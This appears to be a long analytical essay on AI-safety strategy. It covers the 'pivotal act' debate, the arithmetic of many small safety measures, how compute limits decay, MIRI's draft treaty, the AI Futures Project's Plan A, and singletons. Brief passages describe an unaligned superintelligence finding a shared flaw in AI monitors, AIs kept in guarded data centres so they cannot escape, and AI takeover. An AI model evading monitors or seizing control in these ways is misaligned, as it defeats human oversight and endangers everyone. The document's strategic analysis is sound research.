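Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks people should stop using the term "pivotal act". In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Kulveit complained that the term creates an artificial discontinuity between actions and encourages people to come up with heroic ones. Most of the safety of complex systems, Kulveit argued, comes from less dramatic measures. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe, for example, by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that a failure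 in one place doesn't spread. Heroic acts can sometimes work too. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by landing in the control room, shooting everyone and shutting down the reactor safely.

Kulveit also thought that the term makes the problem harder, as an example of what the writer David Chapman calls a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is more difficult to solve. Nanobots that destroy the world's AI chips are easier to picture than hundreds of changes in how laboratories work, but the changes might be easier to make. Dividing acts into pivotal and non-pivotal also tends to lead people to divide AI systems into those strong enough for a pivotal act and those too weak for one, and then to divide safety tools by whether they work on strong systems. Kulveit would rather ask which forces, such as profit, culture or a useful mathematical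 theory, push in a good direction and how to strengthen them.

Rob Bensinger replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a wonderful future without anybody deliberately taking major action. He argued that rules of thumb about complex systems apply to almost everything, so people relying on them would not notice if AGI were an exception. Kulveit had challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past 3 billion years, but Bensinger thought this proved little because AGI is a new kind of event. He also suspected that concrete plans seem harder than vague ones partly because their problems are easier to see.

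According to Kulveit, this reply conflated two claims. The first was that no gradual path to a good future exists, which Kulveit found highly implausible. The second was that such a path exists but humanity won't take it without significant deliberate effort. Kulveit found this plausible, but thought the effort might never include an event that anyone recognised as important at the time.

Raemon took a position between the two. He argued that many vague plans sound helpful but never add up to an exit from the acute risk period, even in combination, but that a plan might still be valuable as part of a group of plans that could work together. Kulveit agreed that asking where a plan is supposed to reach safety is useful, but mostly rejected the assumption that many small changes don't add up.

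Paul Christiano made a similar objection in 2022. He suggested that aligned AI systems could reduce the risk through smaller changes, such as speeding up alignment research and producing convincing demonstrations of the danger. They could also use up the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. For example, if aligned AI had already found and fixed the world's software flaws, an unaligned AI would find it much harder to gain extra computing power by hacking. Christiano concluded that the risk could fall greatly without any single pivotal act, and that searching for one gives people an unrealistic picture of what laboratories should do.

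The strength of this argument depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If its abilities grow over several years, each generation of aligned systems can help prepare for the next, but a system that goes from harmless to unstoppable in a week may arrive before anyone has fixed anything. The events of 2026 give each side some support. The laboratories made their statements after a frightening but survivable incident, and no single actor forced them to respond, which is the kind of gradual correction Kulveit had in mind. But Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November, and very few people had expected those six weeks to be enough.

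A line can also be useful without corresponding to a natural break. Doctors classify blood pressure as normal or high, although it varies continuously, because they have to decide whom to treat. Arbital's line is similarly practical, and is meant to stop researchers from retreating to problems they know they can finish. Even if a harder problem turns out to be impossible, the easier work is still a poor choice if some other neglected problem is solvable and more important. This is a good reason for researchers to ask whether a project would be pivotal before starting it, but a weaker reason to reject an easy safety measure that would certainly help.

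### A hundred and ten small steps

The disagreement about whether small changes add up is partly a question of arithmetic. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, which are 81 times as high. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by only 51/49, or about 1.04. The number of times one would have to multiply by 1.04 to get 81 is easiest to find with logarithms:

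$$\frac{\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}}{\ln\frac{0.51}{0.49}-\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5}}=\frac{4.394}{0.040}\approx 110.$$

The numerator and denominator are both differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Arbital's clearest example of a pivotal card is therefore worth about 110 of Arbital's merely desirable cards.

Moving from 10% to 90% takes more than 80 steps, because a step that adds a full percentage point at 50% adds less when the chance is very low or very high. At 10% it adds only about 0.4 points.

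Other reasonable models give nearly the same answer as using odds. In a model based on Kulveit's power station, each layer of defence cuts the probability of catastrophe by the same proportion. A layer that lowers it from 50% to 49% cuts it by 2%, and going from 90% to 10% takes 109 such layers. If each measure instead reduces the hazard rate by a constant proportion, it takes 106.

Adopting 110 measures is not hopeless, since commercial aviation has far more safety rules than that. Larger measures would also reduce the number quickly. If each raised a 50% chance to 55%, 22 would be enough, and if each raised it to 60%, 11 would be. None of those 11 would be a pivotal act by Arbital's standards, but together they would raise the chance as much as the card that is one.

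It is uncertain whether enough steps of this size exist. Nobody knows how to measure how much a team of outside evaluators, for example, changes humanity's chance of survival, so a step that seems to add one percentage point may add nothing. Yudkowsky would expect many of them to add nothing, because he thinks methods that work on weak systems will fail on systems strong enough to kill everyone. If he is right, a long list of successes with today's models would be very little evidence that humanity's chances had improved.

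The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, so each one multiplies the odds by the same amount no matter how many came before it. In practice, a second team of auditors will mostly find the same problems as the first. If each step is worth 1% less, in log-odds, than the one before, no number of steps can raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to above 86%. If each is worth 2% less, the limit is 45%.

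Competition makes this worse. Suppose two groups each have an independent 68% chance of causing a catastrophe. Humanity then has about a 10% chance of surviving both. If one group became perfectly safe, that chance would rise to only 32%. Any further improvement has to come from changing what the other group does. This is the best argument for Bensinger's side, because most ordinary safety work happens inside the laboratory that pays for it.

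Another difference from the power station is that an unaligned superintelligence would have a reason to look for a way past its safety systems. It might find a single weakness shared by all the layers, such as a flaw in the AI models used as monitors. Layers are still worth having because each one might stop a less capable system, but together they may be much weaker against an intelligent opponent than the multiplication suggests.

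People could deal with some of these problems by planning the steps together, choosing measures that cover one another's gaps and apply to every developer. Critch's pivotal process is a plan of this kind. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch admits that it would involve solving a great many coordination problems, but considers it safer than a plan for one laboratory to do everything, because of how rival laboratories and armed forces would react. If a jointly planned set of measures worked, the set would be pivotal under the working definition, even if every measure in it were merely helpful.

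The steps also have to be taken in time. Taking 110 of them within two years would mean about one a week, and within six months about four a week. Many people can work on different steps at once, and some steps delay the danger, which leaves more time for the others. If the steps taken each year delayed the danger by more than a year, people would never run out of time. If they delayed it by less, people would have to finish before an unknown deadline.

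## How long an act must hold and whom it must bind

When a delay ends, people face the same danger again, so whether the delay is pivotal depends on how long it lasts and whom it covers. Yudkowsky made this point in November 2021, in the LessWrong exchange during which Rob Bensinger rewrote Arbital's definition.

### Chip factories and GPUs

A reader had suggested destroying every chip factory on Earth. Yudkowsky answered that this would be big, but he wouldn't call it pivotal. A generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved enough for AGI to run on the old servers. Everyone would be back in the same position, in a world that was different but not obviously better. The reader concluded from Arbital's new definition that the act would be "borderline".

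Yudkowsky's contrasting example was to melt all the large collections of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and to prevent anyone from building a new system that networks more than one GPU. He counted this as pivotal because it "really actually suspends AGI development indefinitely pending an unlock". The block would stay in place until somebody lifted it, whereas people would start replacing lost factories at once.

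Yudkowsky uses melting GPUs as a stand-in for whatever act would have the same effect, and he does not advocate it. He says he talks about it because it is unrealistic. He expects any pivotal act to shock people, and when they object to this one, he can reassure them that nobody would really do it, because the AI would have to work safely all over the Earth's surface. That poses a much harder alignment problem than the easiest pivotal act he can think of.

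Other participants doubted that even this would last. One pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and chip designers could study the block and make something it didn't recognise. Another expected the nearest government to arrest the team and force its AGI to do other things. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know how to solve the political problem. He counted it as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act, which includes whatever it takes to "prevent things from falling over immediately afterwards".

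The exchange suggests four conditions for an act that works by stopping people:

1. It covers every group that could otherwise build the AI, including groups nobody has noticed yet.
2. It still works after those groups have looked for ways around it.
3. It lasts long enough for people to finish whatever will make the world safe without it.
4. Somebody can lift it once that work is done.

The fourth condition isn't needed to prevent a catastrophe. A block that nobody could ever lift would stop unaligned AGI just as well, but it would also rule out aligned AGI. The fourth condition is also in tension with the third, because anyone who can lift the block at the right time can also lift it too early.

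A halt that binds only some countries gains little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

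### Time bought and time needed

The reader who suggested the chip factories replied that if AI was going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten extra years would give people 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. The reader would definitely call that pivotal. This is a good reply, but ten extra years would still not be enough if alignment takes thirty.

In 2022, Raemon complained that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. Bensinger replied that such a delay can be pivotal, provided people pair it with some way of turning those years into a lasting good outcome. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if a second plan would succeed as long as humanity survived for six years after the first AGI. Raemon answered that the people he had in mind had no second plan and, when he raised this with them in person, seemed not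 to have realized they needed one.

An act delays the danger long enough if the delay lasts at least as long as people need to solve alignment, but nobody knows in advance how long that is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that one year is enough, a 20% chance that five years are, and a 75% chance that thirty are. With one year left, a four-year delay would raise the chance of success from 5% to 20%, but humanity would still probably fail. A 29-year delay would raise the chance to 75%.

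Bensinger prefers an act that lets people delay for as long as they need, which is how he understands Yudkowsky's examples. He distrusts plans that assume people will do something very novel within a fixed number of years, since such assumptions often turn out to be wrong. This is a good reason to avoid a fixed end date, but somebody still has to maintain an open-ended halt. If the halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. An open-ended halt therefore also provides limited time, and people can't know in advance how much.

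An act can also work by reducing the time needed. Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers would do this without slowing down their rivals at all.

Thomas Cederborg argues that even a complete and permanent halt to competing AI projects might give people little extra time. In one of his examples, Dave launches an AI that permanently shuts down every competing project. Without Dave's AI, some other AI would almost certainly have killed everybody. But what Cederborg calls internal time pressure then forces people to launch a second, much more powerful AI very soon, so they must choose its goal quickly. One proposed goal has a flaw that nobody has noticed. If they choose that goal, humanity very gradually dies out over a few dozen generations, and nobody minds by the time it happens.

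Cederborg assumes the internal pressure in this example, but such pressure could have real causes. A government might expect to lose the next election to a party that would use the AI differently, or a company might fear that the army was about to seize its laboratory. Stopping the rivals would then gain only as much time as the people in charge were willing or able to wait.

### How a limit on computing power wears out

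Most detailed proposals for a halt restrict computing power, because chips are much easier to count than ideas. A fixed limit gets weaker every year even if everyone obeys it, because better training methods produce the same capability with less computation.

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes $C_0$ operations with today's methods, and that this number halves every $d$ months. After $t$ months it is

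$$C(t) = C_0\,2^{-t/d}.$$

If governments set the limit a factor $k$ below today's requirement, at $C_0/k$, it holds until $C(t)$ has fallen to that level. Solving $2^{t/d} = k$ gives

$$t = d\,\log_2 k.$$

A thousandfold margin is worth about ten halvings. The table shows how many years different limits would hold.

| Halving time $d$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ | $k = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 4.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
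| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 month | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the halving time $d$ is eight months, a limit ten times as strict lasts only 27 months longer. Slowing the improvement of training methods is more effective, because doubling $d$ doubles how long the limit lasts at any value of $k$.

The same formula applies to people who try to avoid a limit by training on many scattered computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run of this kind has reached about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models. Even if scattered runs never got bigger, one could make up this thousandfold gap and match today's leading models in 6.6 years if $d$ is eight months, or in 2.5 years if $d$ is three months.

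The historical value of $d$ is close to eight months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, so it halves every 7.6 months. Progress is also uneven. According to the same research, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. An equally good invention tomorrow would shorten the time any limit holds by nearly two years.

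There are signs that $d$ is now shorter. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research dramatically, based on METR's estimate that the company's pace has doubled. If training methods are also improving twice as fast, $d$ is about four months.

Data from OpenAI might suggest an even faster pace. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict new text after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

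These figures don't give a value for $d$, because bigger training runs and better methods both lower the loss. If methods had sped up by the same factor of seven, $d$ would be about one month, and even a thousandfold limit would fail within a year. This is probably too pessimistic. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden fall came from fixing this and applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the speed-up can't continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. But Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who thinks that more efficient use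 of computing power accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The evidence favours a value of $d$ below eight months but doesn't show how far below.

A limit might itself make $d$ longer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that many improvements may emerge only in larger training runs. If nobody could do larger runs, researchers might improve their methods much more slowly. Davidson counts METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks as evidence against this possibility.

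Pachocki suggests a different kind of limit, based on the loss itself along with other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better pretraining methods would not make this limit less effective, because they show up directly as lower loss. But developers could get around it by improving the later stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is open to using loss as a limit but warns of drawbacks. As Lorica summarises them, developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning,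 which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to deal with this decay. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join, some of them under pressure from sanctions. Members could not do training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. The upper limit is low enough to rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. People could keep using existing models.

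To enforce the limit, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect any large group of them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside the inspected sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But if the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds every year, a single chip could do the work of today's sixteen within about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure such monitoring is possible and don't think it would be desirable.

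They therefore also propose banning research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. They recognise that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they want a halt that could last for decades, and no fixed limit on computing power could last that long by itself. If the computation needed to train a given system fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 200 trillion over thirty years. A system that took $10^{27}$ operations to train at the start would then take about $5 \times 10^{12}$, which a phone can do in seconds. The trend would presumably stop well before then, but nobody knows where. If the ban slowed the improvement of methods by nine tenths, a limit with a thousandfold safety margin would hold for about 63 years.

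Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches to AI other than deep learning, today's standard method, might need far less computation. The human brain gives some support to this worry. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions about another proposal, estimates that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At that rate, it performs about $10^{24}$ operations in its first 32 years, which is the treaty's upper limit. The comparison is loose, since the count leaves out evolution, which accounts for much of the brain's ability, but it suggests that a sufficiently good learning method could produce human-level intelligence without exceeding the limit.

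Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, which would make a ban easier to enforce. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because a new algorithm would mean that somebody had done forbidden research.

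The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a single internationally monitored project was ready to proceed with caution. Leaders might also want to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power first. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they still want to prepare for a long one because governments can end a halt early if alignment turns out to be easy. Bensinger prefers this kind of open-ended delay, which avoids having to guess how much time people need.

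The treaty might still fail if a country outside the coalition built superintelligence, or if a member did so in secret. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Because the treaty leaves existing chips intact, a country that openly broke it could move quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of the AI they already have.

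The draft is a year old, and one of its assumptions may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research. They wrote that limits on training would not be enough after that point, because people could use existing models to invent more efficient methods. Governments would also have to control how people ran those models, which would be more invasive. If Cotra is right about Anthropic, a treaty signed today would need some of these controls.

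### Plan A

The other detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which describes its "Plan A" year by year. It is a recommendation written as a story, and its authors don't expect things to happen this way. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project writes that it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

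Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training AI there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. Other countries join later in exchange for a share of the benefits. All AI research is public, so that everyone can see what the others are doing.

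The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that China would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

That estimate depends on slowing algorithmic progress. As a rough check, 1.5% is about 1/67, or about six halvings. If $d$ stayed at 7.6 months, it would take less than four years for the hidden chips to be able to do what all the world's chips could do at the start. For that to take more than ten years, $d$ would have to be at least 20 months. This is why Plan A lets computing power grow but heavily limits algorithmic progress. As one of the authors explained under *Additional research for Plan A*, better algorithms spread to secret projects, unlike chips in audited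 data centres.

Alexander gives two other reasons why the deal can't last forever. The first is that treaties collapse. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The second is that training gets cheaper. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, no government can be sure that its rival isn't hiding a few such computers. Alexander concludes that people should finish whatever they want to use the deal for within a decade or two.

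Plan A therefore needs to speed up the work. The two countries stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human geniuses. Enormous numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. They don't have to be fully aligned, as long as they can't escape and people can get useful work out of them.

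Scher and colleagues reject this part of the plan. They think the first AGIs may not be good enough at alignment research to finish it quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident that the first AGIs were aligned or under control. They call relying on automated research "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Whether to rely on it is the main disagreement between the two proposals. The AI Futures Project does so because it doesn't trust a deal to last for the decades that Scher and colleagues are aiming for.

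The plan's last step is meant to remove the deadline. Around 2040, once people are very sure that some AIs are aligned, they give those AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. Nobody could then break the deal by force, and if the AIs needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, Alexander thinks people should let them take that long. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the decade before superintelligence as time for solving alignment, spreading power widely and "keeping the whole thing reversible". The last step is much less reversible than the rest, because governments can withdraw from a treaty but may not be able to take nuclear weapons back from an AI that disagrees.

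In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, readers disagreed about whether to publish research. One argued that free publication has driven most progress in AI, and that somebody would probably discover a learning method efficient enough to make limits on data centres useless. This reader wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances. Another pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about such a method, each could use it without the other noticing, so it wasn't clear how the deal would survive. One of Plan A's authors was open to stricter rules but thought that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how safe AI was.

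The extra computing power is also a danger. *Plan A*'s suggestions for further work mention Tom Davidson's criticism that this computing power is "dry tinder". If the deal broke down, companies and governments could quickly redirect the new chips to the research the deal had held back, and superintelligence might then arrive sooner than if nobody had built the chips.

One alternative, Plan A\*, would limit chips and let algorithms improve as fast as they could under that limit. A member of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who had worked on the scenario thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. By the formula above, a thousandfold limit would hold for that long only if $d$ were 18 to 36 months, between two and five times its historical value. The estimate is therefore plausible only if a shortage of chips would greatly slow algorithmic progress, as Davidson thinks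 it might.

Plan S would shut down development for more than 25 years. One participant wanted to use a long halt to raise human intelligence, arguing that alignment might be as far beyond people today as landing on the Moon was beyond the ancient Greeks. One of Plan A's authors replied that raising the whole population by 45 IQ points would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. If so, a 25-year halt would be too short, unless a much smaller number of enhanced people could do the alignment work.

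## Decisive strategic advantage, singletons and pivotal acts

Any ban on AGI that lasts for decades needs an enforcer, and two of Nick Bostrom's concepts help to determine whether that enforcer would in effect rule the world. A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to take over the world, and a singleton is a world order in which one agency has the final say.

Some people define "pivotal act" in a way that involves both a decisive strategic advantage and a singleton. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a pivotal act as using an aligned AI to halt all competing projects unilaterally "and thereby lock in a good future". Anyone who did that would have to overpower every rival, and could then decide what a good future was. The three ideas are easier to tell apart under the broader working definition, because it allows many governments to act together and doesn't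 require force or AI.

### How big a lead has to be

When Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), he was mainly thinking of an AI project that gets far ahead of the others. Katja Grace writes in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary for a reading group on the book, that whether a project gets so far ahead depends on how fast AI goes from human level to superintelligence, how quickly rivals can copy the leader, and whether governments interfere.

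A lead of a few months might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if progress accelerates. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three months to do the rest. A rival six months behind will still be three months short of the crossover point when the leader finishes. A rival three months behind, roughly the gap Raschka found between the best open-weight and proprietary models, will just be reaching the crossover point, so the leader will have three months to act.

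Paul Christiano dissented in Grace's notes, arguing that new technologies usually spread because a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that the team would only have to outmatch the armies of the northern hemisphere, not the whole economy. Christiano replied that a thousandfold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. By the same calculation, a company that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to outcompete everyone else, so Christiano's argument gets weaker as AI budgets grow.

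Recent writers disagree about whether AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals who have today's AI, but not over rivals who are only slightly behind. Governments that feared being left behind could also steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or fire missiles at them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage. Within months he found an important flaw in one of his main arguments, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the technical possibility "deeply uncertain" but says governments may be extremely worried about it anyway.

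These writers define decisive strategic advantage differently. Bostrom's definition requires only the ability to achieve domination. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* requires the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes and sustain that position indefinitely, which is closer to a singleton. Pimpale's definition requires both the ability and a plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than one's own while continuing to develop it oneself.

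Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the rivals it must overcome. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the agency at the top two essential powers:

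1. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
2. It can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic in which people pursued many different goals. A singleton doesn't need a government. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, they would together count as one agency in Bostrom's broad sense. A moral code could also become a singleton if its followers had to favour one another. Once enough people followed it, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join, and the code might eventually direct behaviour worldwide. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton that hardly anyone noticed, if it guaranteed security in the background and left people to run their own lives.

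Bostrom groups these arrangements together because they can all solve global coordination problems. By 2014 he required that an arrangement be able to solve *all* the major ones, which excludes the United Nations and every other existing institution. A world government on Earth would not qualify either if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could prevent a race to colonise space, which, according to a model by Robin Hanson, would use up much of the resources the colonists were competing for. It could also stop a small group with a technological lead from harming everyone else or taking most of the world's resources.

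The main argument against singletons is that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. If a country adopts a disastrous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places where life is better. Under a bad singleton, there would be no such places. Trying to create a singleton by force could also be very dangerous if other countries were strong enough to resist.

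The singleton hypothesis is that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 Bostrom considered this more likely than not. As historical evidence, he cited the growth of human organisations from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international institutions. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because organisations can get bigger without merging into one. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to more than 190. Better surveillance and lie detection would make central control easier, while cryptography might make it harder. If a singleton did form, surveillance and lie detection might let it last forever.

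A decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology is one route to a singleton. The leader could use its superior technology to prevent others from catching up, especially in areas that mattered for its security. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a less obvious version, in which the leading country or company buys up rare minerals, materials for making chips and good sites for power stations before anyone else realises how valuable they are. No single purchase would look like an attempt to take over the world, but together the purchases could make a temporary lead permanent.

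### An ability, an event and an order

A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, which somebody might have for only a few months. A pivotal act is an action, and a singleton is a lasting way of organising the world. Advantages and singletons can be good or bad, but a pivotal act is good by definition. An unaligned AI could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a singleton without anyone having carried out a pivotal act.

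An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may never use it. The United States may have had one from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why people might hold back. Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Many also follow moral rules whatever the benefits of breaking them. Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty might then do the same to the other twenty-five.

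Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains that Bostrom thinks many of these reasons would not restrain a superintelligent AI. Better technology could also give people less reason to hold back, by making a takeover less destructive. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that a country with superintelligence might be able to change a rival's government without bloodshed, and would have a strong incentive to do so.

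Using a decisive strategic advantage may not make anyone safer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that a state with superintelligence could use threats or war to stop all other AI programs. This could be a pivotal act if the state's own AI were aligned and it stopped the others permanently. But if the state used the same advantage to conquer its neighbours for their oil and left their AI laboratories open, the danger would remain.

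Pimpale would object that an option nobody would ever choose hardly counts as an advantage. A disease that killed 99% of humanity might give a decisive strategic advantage to a terrorist group whose members were immune, but not to a democracy. This is a sensible way to judge real threats. But even on this definition, an advantage doesn't guarantee a pivotal act, because an actor willing to stop its rivals might still not do so.

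A pivotal act doesn't always need a decisive strategic advantage either. Suppose some doctors made a few hundred people much more intelligent than anyone alive today, and this enabled those people to solve alignment. The doctors would have carried out a pivotal act, even though any government could have arrested them.

A treaty is a less obvious case. Pimpale argues that an enforceable treaty creating an international AI project, a "CERN for AI", would give the leading countries a joint decisive advantage. The argument holds if the project keeps developing AI while everyone else has to stop, but not for MIRI's draft agreement, which requires the enforcers to stop too. A joint advantage is also uninformative under Bostrom's original definition, because all the world's governments acting together could already dominate anybody, and the concept is useful only when it describes what some people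 could do to others.

The pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* is different, because one or a few groups have to stop everyone else. Some of the others may be nuclear-armed governments that don't want to stop. An AI that could melt their GPUs despite their efforts to protect them could probably disable their missiles as well. A tool might work only on AI chips, but a group with anything more general would have a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it wanted one. Abuse of that power is a recognised danger of such plans.

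A singleton would not guarantee safety. It could be careful because it would have no rivals to race, but its rulers might still misread a test, or hurry because they were old and wanted a cure for ageing. A singleton with a 10% risk of causing the catastrophe would be much safer than six independent groups with a 10% risk each (about 47% in total). But one with a 60% risk would be more dangerous than all six groups together, and nobody outside it could intervene. A singleton could also be a moral code that united the world, and that code might not mention AI at all. This fits Arbital's view that a world government which monitors dangerous technologies is only a borderline case of a pivotal act. An unaligned AI that took over the world would also be a singleton, and its takeover would be the catastrophe.

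### Whether a permanent ban would need a singleton

It is harder to say whether preventing AGI everywhere and indefinitely would itself amount to a singleton. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. If nobody is ever to build AGI anywhere, some authority must be able to stop everyone who might try, including governments with armies.
2. An authority that can always stop such governments can defeat any threat they pose to it, so it has Bostrom's first power.
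3. People build AGI with chips, electricity and scientific research, which matter to the whole economy. An authority that can stop everyone therefore controls major features of the world, which is Bostrom's second power.
4. An authority with both powers is a singleton.

The first premise has exceptions. People might all lose interest in building AGI, as in Mayer's story of the article that persuades everyone. Bostrom counts universally shared values as a possible singleton, but a single shared opinion about AGI would hardly direct the whole of society. The ban might also become unnecessary if defences became so good that an unaligned AGI could do little damage.

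The word "ever" also sets a stricter condition than a pivotal act has to meet, because a ban only has to last until people have finished whatever will make the world safe without it. For a few decades, two or more great powers might enforce a ban on one another without any of them being supreme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something similar in *Superintelligence Strategy*. As Pimpale explains it, states that thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would have a strong incentive to attack the rival's AI projects first.

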